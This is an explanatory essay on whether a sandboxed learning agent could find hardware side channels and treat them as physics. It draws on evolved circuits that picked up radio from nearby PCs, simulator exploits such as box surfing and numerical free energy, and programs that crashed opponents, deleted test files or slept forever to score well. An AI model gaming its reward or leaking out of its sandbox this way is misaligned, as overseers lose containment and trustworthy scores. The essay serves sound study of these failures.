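# Could a Sandboxed Learning Agent Discover Hardware Side Channels and Treat Them as Ordinary Physics?

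## The question and the terms it needs

A learning agent is a program that improves its choices by trial and error. Developers often train such agents in simulated worlds, where a robot can fall over a million times without damaging a real one. Every simulated world runs on a physical computer, which has properties that nobody wrote into the world. It slows down under load, heats up, and occasionally holds a wrong bit in memory. These properties can affect what the agent observes or the score it gets. The question is whether an agent could learn to exploit these effects as it exploits gravity or friction, as regularities that help it raise its score, without representing a computer or anything else outside its world.

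The answer matters to engineers who want repeatable experiments and to anyone who hopes to use a simulated world as a sandbox, an environment built to stop a program from affecting or learning about anything outside it.

### How the agents learn

At each step, a reinforcement learning agent receives an observation, picks an action, and then gets a number, called the reward, along with the next observation. Training adjusts the agent to increase its total reward. Nobody tells it which actions are good, and an action may pay off only many steps later. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto treat trial-and-error search and delayed reward as the two distinguishing features of reinforcement learning in *Introduction*, the first chapter of their textbook. The computing society ACM (2025) notes that the agent need not know at the start how its environment works or what earns reward. An agent that starts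 without this knowledge has no copy of the rules to check its observations against.

Model-free agents learn only which actions lead to reward in which situations. Other agents also learn a world model, a representation of how their surroundings behave, and use it to predict the effects of their actions.

Evolutionary search works on a population instead of a single learner. The search program copies candidate designs with small random changes, scores the copies and breeds from the best. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) compares this to horse breeding, with a scoring rule, or fitness function, in place of the breeder's taste. For a legged robot, the score might be the distance covered before a fall. A candidate doesn't need senses or memory of earlier trials. Any trait that raises the score spreads, however it does so. Candidates can be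 physical circuits, and one circuit that researchers evolved to oscillate turned out to work as a radio receiver.

### Three layers

The world as specified is the set of rules its designers intended, such as how fast balls fall and which roads cars keep to. The simulator is the program that computes this world and returns the agent's observations and rewards. The substrate is the physical computer that runs the simulator, with its processors, memory, power and surroundings. A bug in the simulator, such as a gap in a wall, would be there on any computer, while a substrate effect depends on the particular machine and what it is doing at the time.

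Game engines, which many researchers use as simulators, show how the underlying computer can affect a simulated world. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues, 2021) describes the loop at the centre of such an engine, which processes inputs, advances the physics by a small time step, and draws a picture. Many engines set each time step to the duration of the previous frame. On a busy computer, frames take longer, so the steps grow and objects can follow different paths. When computing power runs short, the picture can also fall behind the player's commands.

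The same researchers measured how processor load affects CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. They sent cars and pedestrians along set routes at a T-junction and ran each of six scenarios 1,000 times, while unrelated software loaded the processors at levels from zero to 95%. Identical runs should have produced identical paths. With pedestrians alone, the paths matched to within a trillionth of a metre. Two cars that never touched strayed from their average paths by up to 3 centimetres, and when a car hit a pedestrian the deviation reached 59 centimetres. The deviation stayed under a centimetre only before a collision and at loads up to about 75%. The time step was fixed throughout, so variable steps cannot be the whole explanation. The effect can also be rare. In an early trial, 997 of 1,000 runs agreed almost perfectly and three were off by more than 10 centimetres, so a tester who stopped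 after a hundred runs could easily have missed the problem.

Chance and colleagues showed that the state of a computer can move objects in a simulated world. The load in this experiment came from outside the simulation, and no learning agent took part, so it did not test whether an agent could learn anything from the effect.

Human players have taken a hardware effect for a rule of the game. In the arcade game *Space Invaders* (1978), the aliens speed up as the player shoots them. The Register's *Thirty-five years ago today* (2013) traces this to a weak processor, which had one fewer alien to track and animate after each hit and so moved the rest faster. The designer, Tomohiro Nishikado, kept the effect. Arguably it became a rule when he did, although nothing on the screen changed. Whether an effect counts as a leak depends on what the designers intended, which a player cannot see.

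### Channels, faults and leaks

Most of the terms come from computer security. A *side channel* is a physical or timing effect of a computation that reveals information the computation's designers did not mean to reveal. Similarly, a tenant who hears water in the pipes can tell that the neighbour upstairs is taking a shower. The glossary entry for *side channel* from NIST, the US standards institute, covers a program's running time and memory use as well as physical effects such as variations in power consumption.

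A *covert channel* is an unintended path that two cooperating parties use to send information. For example, two bridge partners have one if they agree that a long pause before a bid means a strong hand. The term goes back to *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973), which deals with running an untrusted program so that it cannot pass its user's data to its owner. The paper defines covert channels as those "not intended for information transfer at all". In one example, a program varies its demands on a computer so that a second program can read a message in the machine's changing speed. With a suitable code, any nonzero effect, however small, is enough to send the message.

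*Time Protection* (Ge, Chothia and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes covert channels from side channels by the role of the sender, who colludes in a covert channel but is an unwitting victim in a side channel. Many channels of both kinds arise in the microarchitecture, the internal design of a processor, which chip makers hide from programs. It includes parts such as caches and predictors. Programs that share a processor compete for these parts, which affects how fast each one runs but not its results.

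*Fault injection* means causing hardware to compute or store something wrongly, as when a magnet scrambles the stripe on a hotel key card. MITRE's *CAPEC-624*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack patterns, mentions electromagnetic pulses, lasers, clock glitches and extreme temperatures as methods, and lists physical access to the system as a prerequisite. Physical access isn't always necessary, since software alone can cause errors in some memory chips. The entry also gives "side-channel attack" as an alternative name, but a side channel carries information out of a computation rather than putting an error into it.

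For a simulated agent, the direction of a leak matters more than its mechanism. An *inward leak* is a path by which facts about the substrate or the outside world reach the agent, much as a passenger in a windowless cabin can learn about the weather from the swing of a coat on its hook. An *outward leak* is a path by which the agent's computation affects the outside world or reveals information to it. Lampson's problem concerned outward leaks. Whether an agent might mistake a leak for physics depends first on inward ones.

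### The question in symbols

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, use a notation that suits the purpose. They describe an environment by the probability of each observation and reward, given the history so far and the action just taken. The idealised agent they start from stands outside its environment, and they cite a common comparison with a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons. Write *h* for the history of past actions, observations and rewards, *a* for the action, *o* for the next observation and *r* for the reward. The intended world is then

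P(*o*, *r* | *h*, *a*).

The real machine gives

P(*o*, *r* | *h*, *a*, *z*),

where *z* is the state of the hardware: its backlog of work, its temperature, the contents of its caches, perhaps a flipped bit. Earlier actions may have changed *z*, because different actions give the simulator different work to do.

The agent does not receive *z*. In this respect *z* is an ordinary case of what *Reinforcement Learning*, a 1996 survey of the field, calls hidden state, where observations carry incomplete information about the environment. What the agent's data reflect is an average over the hardware states that are likely after a given history:

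Σ P(*z* | *h*, *a*) · P(*o*, *r* | *h*, *a*, *z*), summed over *z*.

An agent that learns this average well has learned something about the machine, since its predictions reflect how past actions load the processor. But neither the data nor the standard theory labels anything as "hardware". In Sutton and Barto's *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a later chapter of the same textbook, the environment includes everything the agent cannot change arbitrarily, and the boundary between agent and environment marks "the limit of the agent's absolute control, not of its knowledge". A falling ball and an overheating chip are therefore both part of the environment.

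If *z* does not affect *o* or *r*, the real machine's formula equals the intended one for every *z*. The probability of a complete run is the product of the probabilities of the agent's choices, the simulator's responses, and the hardware's changes from step to step. Summing over every course the hardware could have taken gives the probability of the history the agent experiences. The hardware terms sum to one, so the remaining product does not contain *z*. Two agents on different computers would then experience the same histories with the same probabilities, and training would push both in the same direction. An agent can therefore learn a leak only if *z* alters *o* or *r*.

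This assumes that the computer runs the agent itself correctly. A flipped bit in the agent's stored parameters would change its behaviour without passing through *o* or *r*.

The same sum covers outward leaks. The agent's actions may still heat the processor or change its power draw, but that dependence is in the hardware terms, which have dropped out. Training therefore neither strengthens nor removes an outward leak unless the leak's effects feed back into training. This might happen if heat slows the processor and delays the observations, or if engineers notice the effect and it influences which agents they keep. Otherwise, an agent can leak outward indefinitely as a by-product of its actions.

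### Three things to ask of any leak

The condition just derived is that the leak reaches the agent. In principle, an experimenter can test this by varying *z* and checking whether *o* or *r* changes. If a computation's stated inputs alone determine its result, *z* cannot change *o* or *r*. Proposals to block inward leaks by making the computation deterministic rely on this.

Learning can find a hardware effect only if the effect reaches the agent, recurs, and stands out from the noise. For a model-free agent or an evolutionary search, the effect must also change which behaviour scores best. By contrast, a world model trained to predict observations can learn a regularity even if no reward depends on it. An agent would learn little from the three stray runs in CARLA, because they were so rare and no agent's action caused them. Lampson's remark about tiny effects hardly applies to a learner,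 because it concerns two parties who have agreed on a code.

An agent could represent a side channel in three ways. The simplest is a habit of acting a certain way in certain circumstances. An agent with a world model may instead hold something closer to a law of nature, with a variable that stands for the hidden hardware condition. Or it may represent that condition as a fact about a machine that exists outside the simulated world and runs other processes. Only this last kind of agent has anything that deserves to be called a way out of the simulation, though its behaviour may look just like that of the other two.

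### A ball game with thick air

In an example game, balls drop straight down and the agent slides a paddle along the floor to catch them, scoring one point for each catch. The paddle is 12 pixels wide and moves 4 pixels per step while the agent pushes it. The computer can draw up to twenty balls in time. With more than twenty, the positions still update on schedule, but each picture reaches the agent two steps late.

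An agent trained on sparse scenes stops pushing when the picture shows the paddle centred under the ball. In a crowded scene that picture is two steps old, so the paddle has already gone 8 pixels too far, more than half its width, and the ball hits the floor. Here *z* is the drawing backlog, and it alters *o*. The scoring rule is still as specified, but a different action now earns a higher score.

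An agent should learn this easily, because the lag comes every time the screen fills, the number of balls is visible, and each mistake loses a point. A model-free agent would learn to release the button two steps early when the screen is crowded. An agent with a world model might learn a law that we could express as "crowded air is thick, and pushes take longer to get through it." It might also learn to clear balls early, so that the count never passes twenty and the air stays thin. It would then be managing a processor's workload with no concept of a processor in its model.

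Suppose someone starts a large unrelated program on the same computer. The lag now appears with only five balls on the screen, which contradicts the law of thick air. The agent can repair the law by adding an unseen condition, a kind of weather, that thickens the air from time to time. The repaired law may predict the agent's data as well as the true account does, so good prediction is weak evidence that an agent represents a computer. Better evidence would be a model that ties the weather to things outside the game, such as the working hours of the people who share the machine. An agent that has seen only pictures of balls has very little from which to build such a model.

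The game also leaks information outward. The computer's fan speeds up whenever the screen fills, so someone in the next room could count the crowded scenes by ear. The agent gets no signal from this unless that person tires of the noise and starts cutting those games short. Lost time means lost points, so the agent could then learn, as another law of its world, that crowded scenes end the game early.

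## Evolved circuits that used the room around them

The ball game was hypothetical, but evolutionary search has exploited real physical effects that nobody had planned for. In the 1990s, Adrian Thompson and Paul Layzell, at the University of Sussex in England, each used it to design electronic circuits. A program produced the designs, set up each one as a working circuit and measured its output. Because the circuits were tested on real hardware rather than in a simulator, anything in the laboratory that affected the hardware could also affect a circuit's score.

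### A chip that told two tones apart

Thompson's *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* describes a circuit that distinguishes a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz one. Thompson used a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip full of small logic cells that a computer can rewire by loading new settings. The output had to stay at 5 volts for one tone and at zero for the other. Engineers would normally time the waves with a clock or a capacitor that charges at a known rate, but Thompson provided neither. Many people thought the task was impossible because a signal crosses one cell in a few billionths of a second, while the waves last about a hundred thousand times longer.

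The search used a 10-by-10 block of cells in one corner of the chip. A string of 1,800 bits set what the cells did and how they connected, and the first generation was fifty random strings. Each circuit received ten half-second test tones, five of each of two kinds, in random order. Its score was essentially the difference between its average outputs for the two kinds. The program copied the best string unchanged into the next generation and filled the other places by recombining and mutating strings. Higher-scoring strings were more likely to be chosen as parents.

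The best circuit of the first generation put out a constant 5 volts whatever the input. By generation 220, the best one was mostly copying its input. By generation 1,400, the output was mostly high for one tone and mostly low for the other, with strange waveforms in between. The output looked perfect on an oscilloscope by generation 3,500, and the last stray spikes disappeared around generation 4,100. The run of 5,000 generations took two to three weeks.

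The waveforms were strange because the cells were not behaving as logic gates. A logic gate is a small group of transistors that amplifies strongly, so its output normally swings all the way to high or low, and engineers can treat it as a 1 or a 0. This works only if the design follows certain rules, such as using a clock to control when signals may feed back. Thompson imposed no such rules, so selection acted on whatever the transistors did.

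To find out which cells mattered, Thompson fixed them at constant values and checked whether performance suffered. Only 32 of the hundred were needed. Some of these had no wired path to the output, yet fixing them made the circuit perform worse, in one case severely. He suggested that they might act through the shared power wiring or electromagnetic coupling.

Later measurements narrowed down the mechanism but did not fully explain it. While the input wave was high, the circuit settled into a fixed state and showed no activity. Yet within 200 billionths of a second of the wave's fall, the output took the right value for how long the wave had been high, so something other than the logic was keeping time. Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, suggest stray capacitance, meaning charge that collects in parts of a chip where no designer put a capacitor. Neither a digital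 simulation nor a copy made from separate chips worked. The unconnected cells' influence probably came from their position next to the paths of signals whose delays were critical.

The circuit was also sensitive to temperature. During evolution, the chip's case had been at about 31°C, give or take five degrees, and the circuit worked perfectly over that range. Thompson then warmed it to 43°C with a 60-watt light bulb and cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows. At each extreme, the output began to flicker for one of the tones.

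When Thompson moved the circuit to a different region of the same chip, it lost about 7% of its score. Another member of the final population scored within 0.1% of perfect there, and a hundred more generations restored full performance. Layzell (1998) reports in *The 'Evolvable Motherboard'* that the circuit failed to work on another chip or in another area of the same one. Thompson's own figure is more reliable for the same chip.

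Newer chips show the same dependence, sometimes more strongly. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, evolved a circuit that produced pulses and loaded it onto three other chips of the same model. Two gave no output, and the third ran at a quite different frequency. Heating the original chip to 62°C raised the circuit's frequency by several orders of magnitude until the output stopped, and the output returned when the chip cooled. Even a simple oscillator that they designed by hand ran at frequencies from 9.37 to 9.91 MHz on four supposedly identical chips. The maker has discontinued the chip Thompson used, but success at his task does not depend on it. *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) presents a tone discriminator from a replication on current hardware.

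### An oscillator that turned out to be a radio

Unlike Thompson's circuit, which used physical effects inside the chip, some of Layzell's circuits used the room around them. Layzell had built a test board, the evolvable motherboard, on which about 1,500 programmable switches could connect plug-in components in any combination. In the experiment that Bird and Layzell describe, the components were ten transistors. The goal was to evolve a 25 kHz oscillator (a circuit that produces a regular wave by itself) without the capacitors that normally set the timing.

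Transistors wired together at random almost never oscillate, so a score that rewarded only oscillation would give selection nothing to start from. Layzell therefore also rewarded the strength of the output, even if it was only noise. The scoring rule was

fitness = *a* + *k* · (*f*min / *f*max) · (*f*target − |*f*target − *f*|),

where *a* is the average strength of the output, *f* its average frequency, *f*min and *f*max the lowest and highest frequencies measured, and *k* a constant. In words, a circuit earned points for a strong output, plus a bonus that grew as the frequency approached 25 kHz and shrank if the frequency wandered. The equipment took twenty readings, a ten-thousandth of a second apart. At 60 Hz or below, only strength counted, because the British mains supply hums at 50 Hz and Layzell did not want to mistake the hum for oscillation. He had foreseen one signal in the room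 and shut it out.

Ten of the twenty runs succeeded, producing a frequency within 1% of the target and an output of at least 100 millivolts. These were the first oscillators evolved in hardware to reach their target frequency. They were hard to explain. Replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30%, and a simulation that included all the stray capacitance Bird and Layzell expected in the real circuit did not oscillate.

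Some other circuits scored well, but the oscilloscope showed that their output was weak, between 10 and 50 millivolts, and that its frequency fluctuated rapidly. As far as Bird and Layzell could tell, these circuits picked up radio waves from PCs in the laboratory and amplified them, rather than generating a wave of their own.

Nobody had supplied the radio with an aerial, but the copper tracks printed on the circuit board acted as one. They led to an open switch with a resistance of at least 100 million ohms, so very little of the faint signal drained away. In many of the circuits that did not oscillate, the output voltage rose when someone held a hand near the board and stayed up until the person moved the hand away or touched something earthed.

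The scoring rule allowed all this because it depended only on the wave measured at the output, not on where the wave came from. The twenty readings covered only two thousandths of a second, or fifty cycles at 25 kHz, and a signal that drifts over longer periods can hold fairly steady for that long. A signal picked up from outside the circuit that averaged 24 kHz and wandered between 23 and 25 kHz would still earn 88% of the maximum bonus. The points for signal strength, which Layzell had added to get the search started, also favoured amplifiers from the first generation. An amplifier is a step towards an oscillator, but it also has most of what a radio receiver needs.

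The radio field was part of *z*, the state of the physical surroundings, and it changed *r*, the score. The experimenters could not have switched off every computer in the room, because one of them was running the search.

### Dependence on the laboratory bench

An earlier experiment is an even plainer case. Layzell tried to evolve a NOT gate, a circuit whose output is high when its input is low and low when its input is high, with two transistors available. After about 2,500 generations he had a gate that worked almost perfectly, although it had no connection to the zero-volt line and so should not have worked at all. The current was reaching zero volts through the oscilloscope he was using to watch the output, and when he unplugged the oscilloscope, the gate stopped working. The gate worked just as well with different transistors, so it hardly depended on the quirks of its own parts.

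The soldering iron is a less clear-cut case. Bird and Layzell report that some oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench, despite good power supplies and heavy filtering. When they loaded the same design again, it worked whether the iron was on or off. It failed only if they set the switches in a different order. They infer that the circuit relied on some starting condition, perhaps a stored charge, created by setting the switches in the original order. The tiny jolt in the supply voltage from unplugging the iron was apparently enough to disturb the circuit.

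Jason Lohn, who headed a NASA group working on evolved hardware, gave a similar example in Salon's *When machines breed* (2004). His team sometimes ran an experiment with a faulty wire by mistake. When they repaired the wire, many of the most promising circuits stopped working.

### Pask's ear

Bird and Layzell knew of only one earlier device that had built its own sensor in this way. Gordon Pask, a British researcher in cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and animals, demonstrated it in 1958. The device had platinum electrodes in a dish of ferrous sulphate solution, and threads of metallic iron grew between the electrodes where current flowed. The threads conducted better than the liquid, so they drew more current. Threads that carried no current dissolved. The total current was limited, so a thread that drew more left less for the others.

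Pask rewarded the dish by increasing the current, which let more thread grow, but he did not specify what form the growth should take. The threads were sensitive to vibration, temperature, magnetism and the chemistry of the solution, and any of these could influence the growth if it affected the reward. In about half a day, Pask trained one dish to tell a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz one. He grew others that detected magnetism or differences in acidity. Few experimental details are available, and as of 2008 there was no known independent replication, so the tone-detecting dish is weaker evidence than the Sussex circuits.

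Bird and Layzell draw three conditions from these two devices for selection to produce a new sensor. The device must be in the physical world, its parts must have no fixed function, and those parts must respond to many kinds of influence. The copper tracks on Layzell's board were meant to carry signals between components, but they could also act as an aerial.

### Can a simulated world contain a new sensor?

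Bird and Layzell argue that nothing comparable can happen in a simulation, or at least that it is "practically impossible". The programmer must specify how each influence changes each sensor's state, and must leave out most of the world or the program would never finish. The possible interactions between an agent and its surroundings are therefore fixed, and evolution can only choose among them. A radio could evolve in a simulation only if the program included radio waves, and Layzell had no reason to include them.

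They consider the objection that a sensor might still be new from the agent's point of view. They answer that picking a stimulus from a finite list that someone else drew up is not the same as constructing a sensor. Nature has no such list, because something is a stimulus only if some organism has come to respond to it.

The laboratory results give them considerable support. Layzell could reproduce the oscilloscope-dependent gate in simulation only after he knew to include a resistor in place of the oscilloscope. If he had evolved gates in a simulation without that resistor, this gate would have had no path to zero volts and would not have worked.

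A fixed set of rules can still produce sensors that the rules' author did not foresee. *Evolution in Virtual Worlds* (2017) makes this point about worlds that simulate several kinds of physical phenomena. Suppose a program simulates light, heat and motion, and includes one material that warms up in light and another that bends when warm. An organism that joined the two would have a light-driven switch, though nobody had programmed one. Layzell recounts a similar surprise that Thompson had in a simulation of a hundred logic gates. The gates switched in about a billionth of a second, and evolution produced a slow 4 kHz oscillation by combining two fast ones of nearly equal frequency, much as two slightly mistuned piano strings produce a slow throb.

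So the argument holds if a "novel" sensor means one that detects something the program leaves out, but it is too strong if "novel" only means that the designer did not anticipate the sensor. Thompson's simulated oscillator was ingenious, but it relied entirely on gate delays that he had programmed into the simulation.

### The simulator as a physical object

A more fundamental reply is that a simulator is itself a physical process. The computer that runs it also has copper tracks, and radio waves reach them just as they reached Layzell's board, so evolution might make use of them there too.

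In most cases the answer lies in the digital design rules that Thompson did without. In a simulation, the voltage on a transistor is a number in memory. A passing radio wave may nudge the physical voltages that store this number, but the hardware still reads a slightly weakened 1 as a 1, so the number doesn't change. The wave therefore doesn't affect the score, and selection can't favor circuits that respond to it. Under these conditions Bird and Layzell are right, though their explanation is incomplete. Programmers do leave radio waves out of their simulations, but the computer's digital design also prevents real waves from changing the results.

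The reply succeeds when the machine's state affects the computed values. In the driving simulator that Chance and colleagues tested, for example, unrelated work on the processors changed where the simulated cars went. If a score had depended on the cars' positions, and an evolving driver could have affected or anticipated the processor load, selection could have favoured drivers that used it. Nobody had specified that load as a stimulus, so such a driver would have a novel sensor by Bird and Layzell's own definition, under which the device, not the experimenter, determines which stimuli are useful. A flipped bit in memory or a score based on elapsed time could create a similar opportunity.

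Even then, a simulated agent is in a much worse position than Layzell's transistors were. Evolution could assemble an aerial on the motherboard because the designs controlled the physical wiring, which an agent in a simulation can't change. Its actions change only the computer's workload, and it can detect any physical effects only if the program happens to let them reach its inputs.

Evolution also needed a score that improved a little when the circuit improved a little. Thompson's first attempts at the tone task failed because the score registered only whether the output voltage was above or below the threshold between a digital 0 and 1. Digital hardware applies the same sort of threshold to almost every physical disturbance, so a half-built aerial inside a simulation would probably not raise the score. Timing is the main exception. A computation can take slightly more or less time, and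 where the score or the observations depend on that time, small changes can add up. Evolution in simulated worlds would therefore probably find timing effects much more readily than electrical ones.

### Discovery without a model

Lohn was speaking figuratively when he told Salon, "Evolution doesn't want to see that wire fixed." The search program stored strings of bits and their scores, and neither it nor the circuits had any description of wires, radios or rooms. Bird and Layzell call the evolved radio and Pask's ear "epistemically autonomous", meaning that the devices were not limited to channels of information chosen by an experimenter. The term does not imply that a circuit knew what it was receiving.

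An evolutionary search can reasonably be said to discover a physical effect when it comes to favour designs that score well because of that effect. This requires no belief about the effect or concept of it. At most, the design embodies a habit, which is the simplest way an agent could represent a side channel.

The definition also lets experimenters test for discovery by removing the effect and seeing whether the score falls, as Layzell effectively did when he unplugged the oscilloscope. But a fall is not enough to show discovery. Thompson's circuit began to fail when he heated it because it had never had to work on a hot chip, not because it had been using warmth to tell the tones apart. The oscillators that stopped when someone unplugged the soldering iron probably gained nothing from the iron either. To show discovery, an experimenter needs evidence that the effect raised the score during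 the search. The radio circuits provide that evidence, because the signal that earned them points came from the PCs.

Discoveries of this kind transfer poorly to new surroundings. An engineer who understood what the radio circuits were doing could predict that they would fail in a room without computers and could look for another transmitter, but the circuits could do neither. Bird and Layzell compare the circuits to organisms that become efficient specialists because their environment hardly varies.

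Thompson proposed to use this weakness to get more dependable circuits by testing every design on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages. A circuit that relied on one chip's peculiarities would then score badly on the others. Layzell thought this was the only practical method, but he worried that it would also stop evolution from using helpful physical effects that engineers had yet to find. Someone who wants a simulated world without leaks would welcome that loss. But the method removes only effects that differ between the test machines. A radio could have scored well on all ten chips if they had sat in the same laboratory, near the same PCs.

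## Simulated creatures and game players that exploited faults in their simulators

An agent that exists only in software cannot build an aerial as Layzell's circuits did, but it can find mistakes in its simulator.

The evidence is mostly anecdotal. Lehman and colleagues asked researchers for stories of surprising results and chose 32 for publication from about 90 submissions. The stories are first-hand and fact-checked, so they are good evidence that such results occur, but they don't show how often. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a sequel by Dharna, Lu and colleagues, adds 26 cases from machine learning more widely.

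The shallowest exploits used a rule whose consequences the designers had not thought through. Deeper ones used the errors a computer makes when it approximates continuous motion, and the deepest used the limits of the machine's memory.

### Loopholes in the rules

OpenAI trained agents to play hide-and-seek in MuJoCo, a physics engine. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes an arena with walls, boxes and two ramps, where agents could move around, grab objects and lock them in place. Each game lasted 240 steps, and the seekers had to stay still for the first 40% of them. After that, the hiders earned a point at each step if all of them were out of sight and lost one if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers' reward was the reverse, and agents on both teams got no reward for touching a box.

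In Baker and colleagues' hide-and-seek experiment, the hiders learned to build forts out of boxes after about 25 million games. About 75 million games later, the seekers were using ramps to jump in, and after another 10 million the hiders had learned to lock the ramps at the edge of the arena before the seekers could use them. By 380 million games, seekers were climbing a locked ramp, stepping onto a box beside it and riding the box to the fort. The researchers had expected locking the ramps to be the last stage.

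This "box surfing" worked because a movement action applied a force to the agent's body even when the agent was not touching the ground. An agent standing on a box and holding on to it could push itself along and take the box with it, as if a passenger could move a car by pushing on the dashboard. Dharna and colleagues call this a bug in the physics simulator, but by Baker and colleagues' account, the engine was applying the movement rule it had been given. The hiders responded by locking all the boxes.

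The movement rule that let seekers ride boxes had been there since the first game. Seekers probably took so long to exploit it because riding a box gained them little while they could still move the ramps. Baker and colleagues varied the rooms, boxes and starting positions from game to game, and when they reduced this variety, fewer of the stages appeared. Thompson had proposed varying test conditions to stop circuits from relying on incidental features of their surroundings. Here variety helped the agents reach the exploit, and it could not remove the exploit because the movement rule was the same in every game.

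Other tricks in the same arena relied on how the engine handled contact between objects. Hiders pushed ramps out through the walls. According to a list of surprises reproduced by the technology site Packt Hub, seekers found that running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle launched them upward. OpenAI wrote that agents "quite often" exploit an environment or physics engine in unintended ways.

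In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) evolved neural networks that played Atari games from the screen image, which led to the discovery of a bug in *Q\*bert*. In each round, their program made 798 randomly altered copies of a network, played a game with each, and combined the 50 best into the next network. One of the resulting players completed the first level and then hopped from platform to platform, apparently at random. The platforms blinked and the score rose to nearly a million, compared with an earlier best of around 24,000, but the game did not advance to the second level.

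Chrabaszcz and colleagues did not know why this happened. Lehman and colleagues report that even the game's original developers, who had worked on a different version, had not known of the bug. The fault is probably in the game's code, but nobody can be sure which layer it is in while it remains unexplained.

Accounts differ on whether a second *Q\*bert* trick exploited a bug. The player repeatedly jumped off the edge to lure an enemy into following it and dying. According to Chrabaszcz and colleagues, the player regained the lost life through the points it got for killing the enemy, which would make this a legitimate, if odd, strategy. Lehman and colleagues say that the game failed to count the player's death, which would make it a bug.

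### Errors in the arithmetic

In the early 1990s, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of connected blocks, together with the small neural networks that turned their joints. When he selected for swimming, some creatures swam at impossible speeds by rapidly twitching small parts of their bodies.

The cause was the way the simulator calculated motion from one time step to the next. At first it used the Euler method, which assumes that velocity and acceleration stay constant during each step:

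*x*new = *x* + *v* · Δ*t*

*v*new = *v* + *a* · Δ*t*

Here *x* is position, *v* velocity, *a* acceleration and Δ*t* the length of the time step. The assumption is nearly true for slow movements and badly wrong for fast ones. A weight on a frictionless spring, for example, should keep the same energy forever. Under the Euler method, its energy is multiplied at each step by

1 + (2π*f* · Δ*t*)²,

where *f* is the number of swings per second. With a thousand steps per second, a weight that swings once a second gains about 4% in energy each second. One that swings ten times a second ends each second with about fifty times the energy it started with. Sims's creatures had joints rather than springs, but fast twitching had the same kind of effect. The errors added up to free energy, and creatures that twitched faster swam faster and had more offspring.

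The credits of Sims's *Evolved Virtual Creatures* list a Connection Machine CM-5, a supercomputer of the time. The creatures' free energy did not depend on that machine, because working through the same steps with pencil and paper would have produced it too.

Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved simulated soft robots, made of small cells, that exploited a time step that was too long. To save computing time, the simulator set its time step by the number of cells in a robot. It used short steps for robots with many cells, which were assumed to be less stable, and long steps for robots with few. During a long step, a robot's lowest cells could sink into the ground before the simulator checked for a collision and pushed them back up. Repeated pushes made the robot vibrate and move quickly across the floor, so the robots evolved to be tiny. The experimenters stopped this by raising the minimum size,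 changing how the simulator chose its steps and damping contact with the ground.

This exploit came close to depending on the hardware. The simulator set its time step from a cell count, so the step was the same on any computer. But in a game engine that sets each time step by how long the previous frame took, a creature that gave the processor more work could have lengthened its own steps, and the same selection pressure would have favoured creatures that slowed the machine down.

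Robert Feldt found an exploit in 1997 that relied on how computers store numbers. He was evolving programs to brake aircraft landing on a carrier, which scored better when they put less force on the plane and pilot. He got near-perfect results almost immediately, even for heavy bombers. The programs produced forces too large for the simulator to store, so the value rolled over to zero, as an old car's odometer does after 99,999. A force of zero earned a perfect score, although a real pilot would not have survived the landing.

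### A winning move that used up the opponent's memory

In 1997, Risto Miikkulainen's graduate AI course at the University of Texas at Austin ended with a tournament in which the students' programs played five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinite board. Most of the programs used conventional search through possible moves. One was a neural network evolved with a method previously applied to Othello.

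The network took the board as input and output the coordinates of its next move. Its output units used an exponential function so that it could choose from a wide range of squares. With the standard exponential, a signal of 5 gives a coordinate of about 148, and a signal of 20 gives about 485 million. A fairly small mutation could therefore shift a move by an enormous distance.

Networks that opened with a very distant move won many games of tic-tac-toe because the move made their opponents crash and forfeit the match. A mark that far away could hardly help to make five in a row. But no program can store an infinite board, so the opponents stored a finite part and enlarged it whenever a move fell outside. They ran out of memory trying to include the distant move. For a program that stores every square, a move a million squares away in both directions requires a grid of a trillion squares,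 far more than a student's computer could hold in 1997.

These moves were legal, since every square exists on an infinite board, although Lehman and colleagues call them "non-existent". The opponents failed because they tried to fit an infinite board into a finite memory.

The move changed how much memory was in use, which is part of *z*, the state of the hardware. This caused the crash, which changed *r*, the reward, so selection could strengthen the exploit. It was an outward leak, since an ordinary move on the board brought down a running program. With enough memory, the opponents would have survived and the network would have wasted a turn, so the exploit depended on the machine in a way that the swimmers' free energy did not.

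Still, the hardware worked correctly. Every computer has limited memory, and a request for more than is available fails predictably. The network exploited that limit and programs that did not handle it, rather than a physical quirk in the chips.

The network's inputs showed the board and nothing about memory or crashes, so the distant move was represented only as a strong opening. If the network had had a world model, it might have learned the law that a mark placed far enough away wins the game. A student planning the same attack would have needed to know that the opponents were programs that stored the board and could run out of memory.

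Suppose a new opponent stores only a list of the occupied squares, so that a move adds one entry however distant it is. A student who learned this would stop using the trick before the first game, but the network would keep wasting its opening move until further evolution changed it.

The story is limited as evidence because it appeared in print some twenty years after the tournament, and Lehman and colleagues give no figures for the wins, the distances or the memory involved. The mechanism is still simple enough to be convincing without them.

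Programs in two automatic program repair experiments also exploited features outside their assigned task. In one experiment, candidate programs scored well if their output matched the contents of certain target files. One candidate deleted the files, which left the test nothing to compare, so every candidate got a perfect score. In the other, the experimenters limited how much processor time a program could use. GenProg, the repair system, produced programs that slept forever, because sleeping uses no processor time. The operating system manages files and processor time, so both exploits relied on software outside the task and not on the physical hardware.

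### Why an exploit looks like physics from the inside

A fault in a simulator can be as useful to a learner as a law of nature if it produces the same result under the same conditions and the agent can trigger it again to earn reward. In hide-and-seek, the agents observed the positions and speeds of boxes. These observations had the same form whether a box was sliding along the floor or an agent was riding it, and nothing in them marked this "box surfing" as a mistake. The researchers recognized it as absurd because they knew how real boxes behave.

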